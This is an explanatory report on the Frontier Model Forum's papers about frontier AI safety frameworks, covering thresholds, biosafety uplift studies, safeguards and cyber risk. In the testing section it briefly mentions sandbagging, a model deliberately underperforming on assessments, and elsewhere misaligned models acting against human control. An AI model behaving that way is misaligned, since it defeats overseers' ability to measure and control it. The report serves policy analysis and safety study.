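# The Frontier Model Forum's work on AI safety frameworks

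## The Frontier Model Forum and how its workstream began

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation that works on the safety and security of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all build such models, founded it in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the six companies fund the Forum through fees. One of its workstreams (standing programmes of work) deals with safety frameworks, the policies AI companies publish on how they will handle severe risks from their own models. Between July 2024 and February 2026, the Forum published nine papers on what these frameworks should contain and how companies can carry them out.

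### What a safety framework is

A company uses a safety framework to state which severe risks it tests its models for, which results trigger action, and what that action is. Most of these risks could kill many people or do damage on a national scale, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack infrastructure.

The core of a safety framework is a conditional promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces a simple one from OpenAI's framework, covering biological and chemical weapons. If a model can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The condition is called a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company sets in advance.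 The safeguards might include training the model to refuse certain requests, watching for misuse, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. OpenAI itself chooses the threshold and judges whether the safeguards are good enough, so the promise depends heavily on how it interprets words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently".

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023. It describes them as protocols that companies adopt to keep the risks of developing and deploying advanced models at an acceptable level. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 ("scaling" here means building larger and more capable models). OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework later that year.

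Companies often revise these documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, five of them from 2026. Papers that describe companies' current frameworks, including the Forum's, therefore go out of date quickly.

### The organisation behind the workstream

The Forum sets out three mandates in *Our mission*: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The work on safety frameworks falls under the first. The Forum focuses on risks to public safety and security, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations rather than charities, and it has a policy against lobbying.

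A company that wants to join must meet three criteria, which the Forum spells out in *Membership*:

- It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must have a track record on safety. That includes public guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models, and internal reviews that can delay or suspend a release.
- It must take part in the Forum's activities and commit to supporting it financially for at least three years.

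The Forum defines a "frontier" model more loosely than the word suggests. It counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify while trailing the leaders by most of a year. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to bring in more companies that could contribute. The second membership criterion is harder to meet. It requires public guidelines and a review that can stop a release, which together come close to being a safety framework, so a firm without something similar would struggle to join.

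The member firms control the Forum through an operating board of their representatives, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one from each firm. Most work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Microsoft's representative is its chief responsible AI officer. In its founding announcement, the Frontier Model Forum (2023) also promised an Advisory Board to help guide its strategy and priorities, but its current description of its governance covers only the director and the operating board.

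The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its annual report. Programmes took between 55% and 61% of spending in the two years, and administration took most of the rest. The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative to which the founding firms and several philanthropies contributed, but that money goes to research grants. The operating budget is too small to fund much in-house testing of frontier models, so the Forum has to rely on people who do that work at the member firms for knowledge of how testing and safeguards work in practice.

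The Forum's membership appears unchanged in late 2026. *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) written testimony to a US House subcommittee on 4 June, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six member firms. *Publications*, the Forum's dated list of its papers and announcements, runs to the end of July 2026 and shows no new member after Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024.

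Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, may soon have a second body for similar work. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies planned a standards organisation without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and that the plan covers standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Forum has already published papers on testing, incident reporting and outside assessment.

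### Seoul and the Paris deadline

The workstream was prompted by the AI Seoul Summit, which the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea held on 21 and 22 May 2024. At the summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Among other things, they pledged to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists all six Forum members among the signatories, including Amazon and Meta, which had joined the Forum the day before the summit opened.

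Most signatories did not yet have a framework to publish. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that at least 12 companies had one in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. The number at the end of 2024 was therefore unlikely to be more than about six. Signatories without a framework had about nine months to write a type of document that had existed for less than a year and had no agreed template.

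The Forum published its first papers during those nine months: a brief on evaluations in July 2024, one on the components of a framework in November, and one on thresholds on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The Forum has not said that Seoul was the reason for the workstream, and it lists under the same heading an explainer on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) from October 2023, before the Seoul pledge. But the timing of the later papers is consistent with a link, and the Forum cited the pledge as part of the background when it introduced its technical reports in April 2025.

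At the Paris summit, the Forum held a side event titled "Securing the Future of AI: Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches". According to the annual report, panellists discussed the core components of a framework, open questions about design and implementation, and steps towards aligning standards globally. Harmonising frameworks has been the Forum's declared aim since. In April 2025 it wrote that companies increasingly agreed on the overall structure of a framework but still varied significantly in how they implemented it. It argued that more similar practices would let outsiders know what to expect of a company and compare firms' assurances.

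By then 12 companies had published frameworks: the Forum's six members and six non-members (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI). The total has barely changed since, if at all. METR still counted 12 in December 2025, as did Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, last revised in March 2026. Nearly all the growth in 2025 must therefore have come in the first months of the year, around the Paris deadline.

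Four more companies signed the commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20, but not every signatory kept the promise. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That leaves ten of the original 16 with the kind of framework they pledged.

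Since 2025, legislators have also pressed developers to publish frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

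### How the papers come about

The Forum has disclosed little about its method. The first brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, said the series would draw on interviews and workshops with safety experts from across the member firms, with input from outside researchers "where possible". *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, which describes the workstream, lists both member firms and external experts as sources of expertise and promises "careful review" before publication. The Forum publishes the papers under its own name and invites researchers and organisations who want to help refine the frameworks to get in touch.

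The Forum's list of publications includes no drafts, comments from outside reviewers or record of points on which member firms disagreed. In its descriptions of the workstream, the Forum does not explain whether the director, the board or each firm separately approves a text, or whether one firm can block a sentence that the other five accept. It is slightly more open about its biosafety workstream, where it describes bi-monthly meetings of an expert group with members from inside and outside the firms. Without knowing how texts are approved, readers cannot tell whether an agreement reported in a brief is a view that all six firms hold firmly or the most that the least willing firm would accept.

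The nine papers, with dates from the Forum's list, are these:

| Date | Title | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2024 | Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations | Issue brief |
| 8 November 2024 | Components of Safety Frameworks | Issue brief |
| 20 December 2024 | Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations | Issue brief |
| 7 February 2025 | Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks | Issue brief |
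| 22 April 2025 | Frontier Capability Assessments | Technical report |
| 18 June 2025 | Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks | Technical report |
| 30 June 2025 | Frontier Mitigations | Technical report |
| 4 August 2025 | Third-Party Assessments | Technical report |
| 13 February 2026 | Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks | Technical report |

An issue brief is short and sets out definitions or preliminary agreement among the firms. A technical report is longer and describes how companies carry out one part of a framework. The papers on capability assessments and on third-party assessments are both technical reports, though they can easily be mistaken for briefs because the Forum had already covered evaluations in briefs. The Forum announced the first four reports as a series in April 2025 and finished the series in under four months. The cyber report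 came half a year later and was not part of the original plan. The five issue briefs that the Forum published between then and the end of July 2026 appear from their titles to cover other subjects, including AI agent security and incident reporting.

The word "safety" disappears from the titles partway down the table, and the Forum also dropped it from the workstream's name. The Forum's earlier description, which lists papers up to the thresholds brief of February 2025, was headed *Safety Frameworks Workstream*. The later description, which lists papers up to June 2025, uses the present name, "Frontier AI Frameworks". The two descriptions otherwise differ in only a few phrases. "Safety practices" became "safety and security practices", "safety frameworks" became "risk management frameworks" in one place, and metrics for "safety assessments" became metrics for "capability assessments". The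 Forum gives no reason for the change in either description. In its annual report, it also applied the new wording to older work, listing the November 2024 brief as "Components of Frontier AI Frameworks".

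## What the briefs say a safety framework should contain

In November 2024, three months before the Paris deadline, the Forum published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an outline of a safety framework. The paper gives what it calls a "preliminary consensus" among the member firms. The Forum had little to generalise from at the time, and cites four existing frameworks, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Magic, a company that builds coding models.

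The Forum based its outline partly on the Seoul commitments, which have eight numbered clauses in the text that AGORA archived. Companies pledged to assess the risks of their models throughout development and use (I), to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced (II), to explain how safeguards would keep risks within those thresholds (III), to set out how they would respond if a model exceeded them (IV), and to keep improving at all four (V). The other three clauses concern internal responsibility (VI), openness to the public and governments (VII), and the role of outsiders, if any, in checking the company's work (VIII).

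In its footnotes, the Forum matches these clauses to the five components of a framework:

| Component | What the Forum asks of a company | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Identify severe risks and explain how it keeps an accurate picture of them | I |
| Thresholds | Define the points at which a model needs stronger safeguards or becomes unacceptable without them, and explain the choice | II |
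| Assessment | Describe how and when it will check whether a model has reached a threshold | I and II |
| Mitigation | Describe the safeguards for each threshold, and what it will do if they are not good enough | III, IV and V |
| Governance | Explain how it will make sure that staff follow the framework, who oversees this, and how it will update the framework | VI, VII and VIII |

In some places the Forum is more specific than the commitments. It wants every framework to cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, while Commitment I names no particular risks. It suggests finding risks through threat modelling, a structured exercise in which experts work out how a model could lead to harm. It also gives examples of when to repeat an assessment, such as each time a model's relevant capabilities grow twofold, fourfold or sixfold.

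The Forum's outline omits three parts of Commitment II, under which companies should monitor how close a model is to a threshold, align their thresholds with relevant international agreements, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It does repeat that commitment's request for outside advice on thresholds, including from governments, but mistakenly credits the sentence to Commitment I.

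The Forum is least demanding on governance. In Seoul, companies pledged to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carrying out their commitments. The Forum writes only that a framework "may list" the company's measures for internal compliance, where this is feasible and other documents don't already cover them. Under Commitment VII, companies also agreed to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, details that the companies cannot publish. The Forum's outline has no equivalent.

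### The pledge to stop

In Commitment IV, the strongest of the eight, companies promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, stays below their thresholds. If they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

In the body of the Forum's brief, a company without effective safeguards commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment". In the summary table, the company commits to "pause development or deployment to the public" if the remaining risk is too high.

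Both versions narrow the pledge. In the first, restricting development and deployment is only an example of appropriate action, so a company could choose something milder. In the second, a company that promises to pause development or deployment can keep its word by pausing only one of them, whereas the promise in Commitment IV not to develop or deploy a model rules out both. The words "to the public" also limit the promise about deployment to public release.

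On a more charitable reading, a pause that lasts until safeguards work is close to what Commitment IV requires, since that clause also applies only while safeguards fall short. The Forum also had no power to rewrite the pledge, and it acknowledges that other approaches could meet the commitments. Still, a company that used the brief as a template could write a framework that fell short of what it had promised in Seoul.

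The main gap is that the Forum does not explain whether internal use of a model counts as development, deployment or neither. A company might find that its new model could carry out severe cyberattacks and that its safeguards don't hold. Under Commitment IV, it should stop developing the model. Under the wording of the Forum's table, it could keep the model from the public while its own engineers went on using it. Someone could still steal the weights, although the Forum recommends security against theft, and a model that acts autonomously could do damage from inside the company.

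This matters more now than it did in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging earlier, during development. Some newer rules address internal use directly. METR quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories will go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they review their safeguards before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". Some member firms also go further than the Forum's wording. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that it deploys only internally, and Google DeepMind requires a review before large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

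The Forum also wrote in 2024 that every existing framework included a commitment to act when safeguards fall short, though very few frameworks existed then. A stricter version of that claim does not hold for later frameworks. In the latest edition of *Common Elements*, from December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both. Amazon, a member firm, promised to withhold an unsafe model from deployment but set no condition for halting its development, which would satisfy the Forum's table but not Commitment IV.

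### Four types of threshold

A promise to stop at a threshold means little until a company decides what the threshold measures. The Seoul commitments let companies base thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting where people will use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, compares four options.

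A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used in training. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and developers can measure the amount fairly easily. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, so a fixed limit could miss small, harmful models. It could also give evaluators too many large, harmless models to assess. The Forum concludes that compute is at best a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

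A risk threshold limits the estimated harm itself, usually by combining how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. A hypothetical company might refuse to release a model with more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a thousand deaths. This is the most direct measure, and aviation regulators use a similar one when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Those regulators have long accident records and understand how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no comparable record, their models may fail in new ways, and the harm depends heavily on how people and institutions respond. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Forum thinks that decision should involve more people than the developers.

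A capability threshold specifies an ability that could create an unacceptable risk if a model had it without safeguards. The Forum's example is giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Such an ability is more closely tied to harm than an amount of computation is, and evaluators can test for it more easily than they can estimate the probability of an attack. But they can infer little from an ability alone about who will use the model or how.

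To set an outcome-based threshold, a company first lists outcomes it considers intolerable. It then describes scenarios in which someone could use a model to bring them about, and tests whether the model would uniquely make a scenario possible. Because many abilities have both good and bad uses, it can help to test for a harmful scenario rather than for the ability alone. The Forum acknowledged in a later brief that it is difficult to write scenarios that are realistic and complete. The Forum's source for this approach is Meta, which had published its framework four days before the thresholds brief came out.

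Capability thresholds had become the most common type. The Forum explains this as a compromise, since capabilities are closer to actual risk than compute is and easier to measure than risk. METR later found such thresholds in nine of 12 frameworks, including those of all six member firms. The Forum's argument is mainly about what companies can measure, though. A capability threshold marks the point at which a company should start worrying, but it doesn't set how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place.

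### From capability to residual risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) describes two thresholds that companies typically apply in sequence.

The company first applies the capability threshold, asking whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without additional safeguards. Crossing this threshold may call for more rigorous assessment and stronger protection, though harm will not necessarily follow. The company then applies the residual-risk threshold, asking whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to deploy or train further. The answer depends on what the model can do, how well the company expects the safeguards to work, and how well society could withstand an attack.

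Commitment IV is hard to apply without something like the second threshold. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens may still have the knowledge to answer them, and so still exceed the capability threshold. A company with only that threshold would have no way to say that safeguards had made the model acceptable. In November 2024, the Forum treated criteria for deciding this as optional, writing that frameworks "may also outline" them. By June 2025, it described them as a normal part of how frameworks operate.

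According to the Forum, this structure helps companies prepare for dangers that have not yet appeared. They avoid paying for safeguards before they need them, and they know in advance what should prompt them to act.

The weak point is the wording of the residual-risk thresholds. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce potential harms". Meta's approach is more structured, sorting models into moderate, high and critical risk for a particular kind of release. None of these criteria specifies an amount of risk that an outsider could check, so the second step still requires the difficult judgement that made risk thresholds impractical.

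### The biological weapons threshold

The clearest example of a capability threshold comes from *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief the Forum published in May 2025 outside the frameworks workstream. The brief reports that the frameworks of all six member firms contain slight variations on the same threshold.

A model crosses the threshold if it could "significantly" help people who have little scientific training, whether they act alone or together, to acquire, make or use a biological threat. The Forum measures this help "compared to other available resources" and calls it "non-expert uplift". Uplift means how much better people do with the model than without it.

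The Forum recommends using the threshold together with other biosafety thresholds, mainly to decide whether to assess the model further or add safeguards. Crossing it does not automatically block a release. The Forum reasons that information alone may not be enough, because an attacker would also need dangerous materials and access to a laboratory.

The Forum also concedes that nobody has defined "significantly". Companies use that word or similar ones, such as "meaningful" and "material", and then have to judge for themselves how much help is too much. It warns that this could make their results hard to compare and suggests that the firms agree on a definition. The thresholds it collected in May 2025 differ in other ways as well:

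| Company | Who receives the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Cause a mass casualty event |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work |
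| Microsoft | An actor with low skill | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |

Because of these differences, a model that helped a novice make a known pathogen, but not release it reliably, could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Amazon's. The companies also compare their models with different baselines. For example, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses the online resources available in 2023. The companies therefore agree much more about the kind of danger to look for than about when a company should act.

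The Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring how much models help people with little expertise. Several frameworks have further thresholds for models that help trained scientists or state programmes develop new or especially dangerous weapons.

### Autonomous behaviour joins the list

The Forum changed its position on which risks belong in a framework. In November 2024, it mentioned increasingly autonomous AI as a possible addition to CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, but wrote that there was no broad consensus on further risk domains. When it restated the five components on 22 April 2025, it still named only CBRN and cyber risks. In its June report, it listed "advanced autonomous behavior threats" as a third domain on which consensus was emerging.

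The new domain combines two different dangers. A model might pursue aims that conflict with what people want, including unintended aims that emerged during training. Or AI systems might improve themselves rapidly, for example by automating all of AI research, and leave people too little time to deal with other risks.

The June report also explains why only some risks deserve this special treatment. A risk qualifies if the model makes it worse than existing tools do, it has a credible route to severe, large-scale harm, and that harm could happen very quickly or be irreversible. To indicate the scale, the Forum mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Autonomous behaviour does not fit these criteria neatly. The Forum calls the risk entirely novel and notes that there are no established methods for assessing it, which makes it harder to show a credible route to harm.

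The Forum doesn't explain what changed its mind. The most likely reason is that all six member firms had frameworks by June 2025, and most covered some form of autonomy. But the Forum reports only that each member's framework included at least two of the three domains, so a company could leave autonomy out. Meta did, according to METR's December 2025 edition. Its framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and treated automated AI research only as something that might strengthen a model's other abilities. The other five covered automated AI research or self-improvement, but only Google DeepMind also listed misalignment, the danger of a model working against human control, as a separate risk.

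### The Forum's outline and METR's list

METR looked for common features before the Forum published its outline. The first edition of *Common Elements* came out in August 2024, when METR had three policies to compare. In the components brief, the Forum cites it as a source of examples and credits an earlier METR post with early thinking on the subject.

The Forum writes on behalf of companies that have frameworks, and recommends what a framework should include without quoting any of them. METR writes from outside those companies and summarizes what they have already published. It quotes named firms at length under each heading, so readers can check the summary against the companies' own words.

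METR's latest edition has nine elements and the Forum's list has five, mostly because they divide the subject differently. METR has separate elements for protecting model weights, safeguards on deployment, the conditions for halting deployment, and the conditions for halting development, while the Forum puts all four under mitigation. METR's separation is useful because it makes it easier to spot frameworks, such as Amazon's, that promise one kind of halt without the other. The Forum makes risk identification a separate component, while METR covers it in its discussion of capability thresholds.

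Only METR's list includes full capability elicitation, which means trying hard to bring out everything a model can do during testing. Evaluators might retrain a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, or give it tools that an attacker would have. Without elicitation, a company could conclude that a dangerous model was below its threshold because testing didn't reveal what the model could do. The Forum left elicitation out of its 2024 outline, but by December 2025 METR found it in the frameworks of all six member firms.

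### The missing papers on governance

The Forum said in the components brief that future briefs would examine governance and transparency in more depth. It suggested they might cover how a company makes sure its staff follow the framework, how outsiders could check this, and what a company should publish about its models and tests.

The Forum has delivered part of this. In March 2025 it published a brief on reporting the results of biosafety evaluations, and in August 2025 a report on third-party assessments. A brief on sharing information and responding to incidents followed in May 2026, and it discusses how developers can voluntarily warn one another and governments about new risks. But none of the papers on the Forum's publications list is devoted to internal governance, and its description of the workstream still mentions "specific governance and transparency mechanisms" only as a subject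 on which it may publish.

The gap matters because companies interpret their own thresholds. Under the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

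## How models are tested, safeguarded and checked by outsiders

When a company wants to release its most capable model so far, its safety framework may require safeguards if the model could significantly help people with little scientific training make a biological weapon. The company then has to find out whether the model can do this, choose safeguards if it can, judge whether they work, and decide whether outsiders should check the result. The Forum's technical reports cover each of these steps.

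The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of test, ranging from indirect ones that take few resources to realistic ones that take many. A company can in principle work through them in order and stop once it has shown that the risk is low enough, though in practice it may run several at once or return to an earlier one.

### Comparing the model with an older one

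In a relative capability assessment, the company compares the new model's scores with those of a model it has already assessed. It mostly uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. For biology, the Forum mentions LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and WMDP, which covers knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. General science tests are also useful because they can reveal improvements that specialised tests miss. The assessment takes a few days.

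The company can clear the new model by showing that it is weaker than one it judged safe without safeguards. It can also show that the new model is about as capable as one that is safe with particular safeguards, and use the same safeguards again. Our imagined model is the company's most capable so far, so it is unlikely to qualify either way. The method works better for smaller models and minor updates.

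Benchmark scores are only indirectly related to how dangerous a model is. A model could gain an ability that helps with laboratory work, such as interpreting images, without scoring higher on general tests. It could also score badly because it refused to answer. And once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to show which is more capable.

The comparison also carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement. When a model seems far from a threshold, the Forum accepts modest improvements without a deeper assessment, but a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one. The Forum partly addresses this by saying that developers may decide in advance how much improvement, or how much time, should trigger a fuller assessment.

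### Looking for the decisive obstacle

In a bottleneck assessment, experts first identify what currently stops people from causing severe harm. If they think most novices would fail for lack of laboratory skill, the company tests whether the model can make up for that lack. For example, it might ask the model to troubleshoot virology experiments and compare its answers with those of specialists. For a model near a threshold, this takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results need following up.

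The Forum now recommends elicitation, which its 2024 outline left out, and suggests matching the effort to what a realistic attacker could manage. Even attackers with few resources can often get round refusals, so testers should use a version of the model that rarely refuses.

If the model can't remove the obstacle, the company can argue that the obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model. If the model removes every obstacle the experts identified, the company can add safeguards as a precaution or run a more realistic test.

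It is hard to decide how well a model must do before it counts as removing an obstacle. Companies often use expert performance as the threshold. If novices still do much worse than experts even with the model's help, companies treat that as evidence of low risk. The Forum acknowledges that this approach assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only when performance is near expert level.

The experts may also pick the wrong obstacle. A model that is poor at devising new biological threats might help an attacker in some way nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that each fail alone, or use tools that came out after the assessment. The Forum therefore suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid for only a limited time.

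### Simulating the threat

In a threat simulation, the company recruits novices and gives some of them the model and the rest only ordinary resources. Both groups attempt safe tasks that stand in for a large part of an attack, so the test doesn't depend on experts having found the right obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls this an uplift study and treats the difference between the groups as an indication of marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what is already possible.

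The Forum doesn't say how long these studies take. It calls them extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically, rather than for every model, to measure the general level of risk.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Ten of 50 novices succeed without the model, and 18 of 50 succeed with it. The success rates are 20% and 36%, so the uplift is 16 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

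√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 50) ≈ 0.088, or 8.8 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of 16, from roughly minus 1 to plus 33.

This result settles very little, because it is compatible both with a model that doesn't help at all and with one that raises the success rate from 20% to more than half. The company could correctly say that it found no statistically significant effect, and a critic could correctly reply that the best estimate is a near-doubling of the success rate. The company would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 16 percentage points.

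Even if a bigger study showed that the uplift was exactly 16 points, the company would still have to decide whether that counts as "significantly" helping novices, a word the biosafety threshold doesn't define. It would also need to estimate how many people might attempt an attack and whether they could get the materials. The study removes some real-world obstacles by giving participants a laboratory and a clear goal. The Forum acknowledges at the end of its report that it gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to require safeguards.

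*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. One group could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other could use the internet but no AI models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

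Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the low completion rates limited what the trial could detect. People with models tended to get further through the procedures. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval again included the possibility of no effect.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5% to over 17%. A company relying on such tests could conclude that its model was dangerous, even though a laboratory trial might find no clear effect. The laboratory result is also weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable than those of mid-2025.

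All three kinds of assessment can also fail if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This possibility makes a low score weaker evidence of safety. In April 2025, the Forum wrote that sandbagging did not yet appear to be a significant risk, although some developers had begun to check for it. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists models that might conceal their capabilities among the problems that assessment methods must address.

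### Adding safeguards

Suppose the company decides that its model may have crossed the biological threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes five kinds of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Example for the biology model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model can do | Filter dangerous material out of the training data | Vaccine research needs much of the same knowledge, and the model may work out the rest |
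| Training its behaviour | Teach the model to refuse dangerous requests | Users can disguise requests, and a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo the training |
| Detecting and blocking misuse | Use a classifier, a program that screens requests and answers | Attackers can split a request into harmless-looking parts or spread it over several accounts |
| Controlling access | Offer a less restricted version only to verified medical researchers | The company must verify users and monitor them without invading their privacy |
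| Supporting outside defences | Help improve screening of DNA orders or detection of outbreaks | Other organisations have to do most of the work |

Companies usually combine several of these. The Forum reports that they currently rely more on safeguards that work after release than on experimental ways of removing dangerous knowledge. That is a problem if a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the company's classifiers. The Forum notes that developers of such models may need different practices, but it doesn't set out a separate approach.

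The company can start evaluating its safeguards by testing each one alone. For a classifier, it measures recall (the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches) and precision (the share of flagged requests that are dangerous). A stricter classifier catches more attackers but also blocks more legitimate biologists.

The company then tests the safeguards together, because the same request may get past more than one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and the classifier would catch 90% on its own. If their failures are unrelated, one request in 100 gets past both. If every disguise that works on the model also works on the classifier, one in ten does. Companies can look for such weaknesses with internal teams, specialist firms or rewards for outsiders who find a way through. The Forum reports that many companies give testers at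 least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that the tests don't understate the risk.

Finally, the company must judge the risk that remains. Some developers have begun to model this risk by combining test results with experts' estimates of how many people might attempt an attack and how hard they would try. Some also write out the argument for release, including its evidence and assumptions, in a document inspired by the safety cases that other industries use. Anthropic did something similar for Claude 4, explaining its safeguards, why it considered the remaining risk low enough, and what it had to keep doing for the safeguards to stay effective.

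Such a document gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. But the estimated number of likely attackers is partly guesswork, and the company can compare the result only with the loosely worded threshold for residual risk in its own framework.

### What changes for cyberattacks

The first four technical reports apply to several kinds of risk. The February 2026 report was the first to focus on a single kind, cyber risk. It describes an emerging consensus on two thresholds, one for models that significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and one for models that carry out whole attacks by themselves.

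The report's own table of company thresholds shows much looser agreement. Only Microsoft's thresholds mention low-skilled attackers. Amazon's describe a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, and the other four companies' specify no skill level. Only Meta's and OpenAI's explicitly describe automating an attack from end to end. But every company's thresholds except Google DeepMind's include the discovery of new software vulnerabilities in some form.

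The Forum acknowledges that "significant" help is as undefined here as in biology, and that companies don't agree on what counts as a well-defended target. It suggests testing whether a model is much better than existing tools at planning attacks, finding unknown vulnerabilities, writing complex malware, gaining deeper access to a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. The Forum says companies should consider these results together, since one test is unlikely to be enough, but that it remains unclear which combination of evidence would be.

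The tests have limits. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model tries to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden item. The solution may have been in the model's training data, and the goal is clearer than a real attacker's would be. Cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, are more realistic but may have no defenders.

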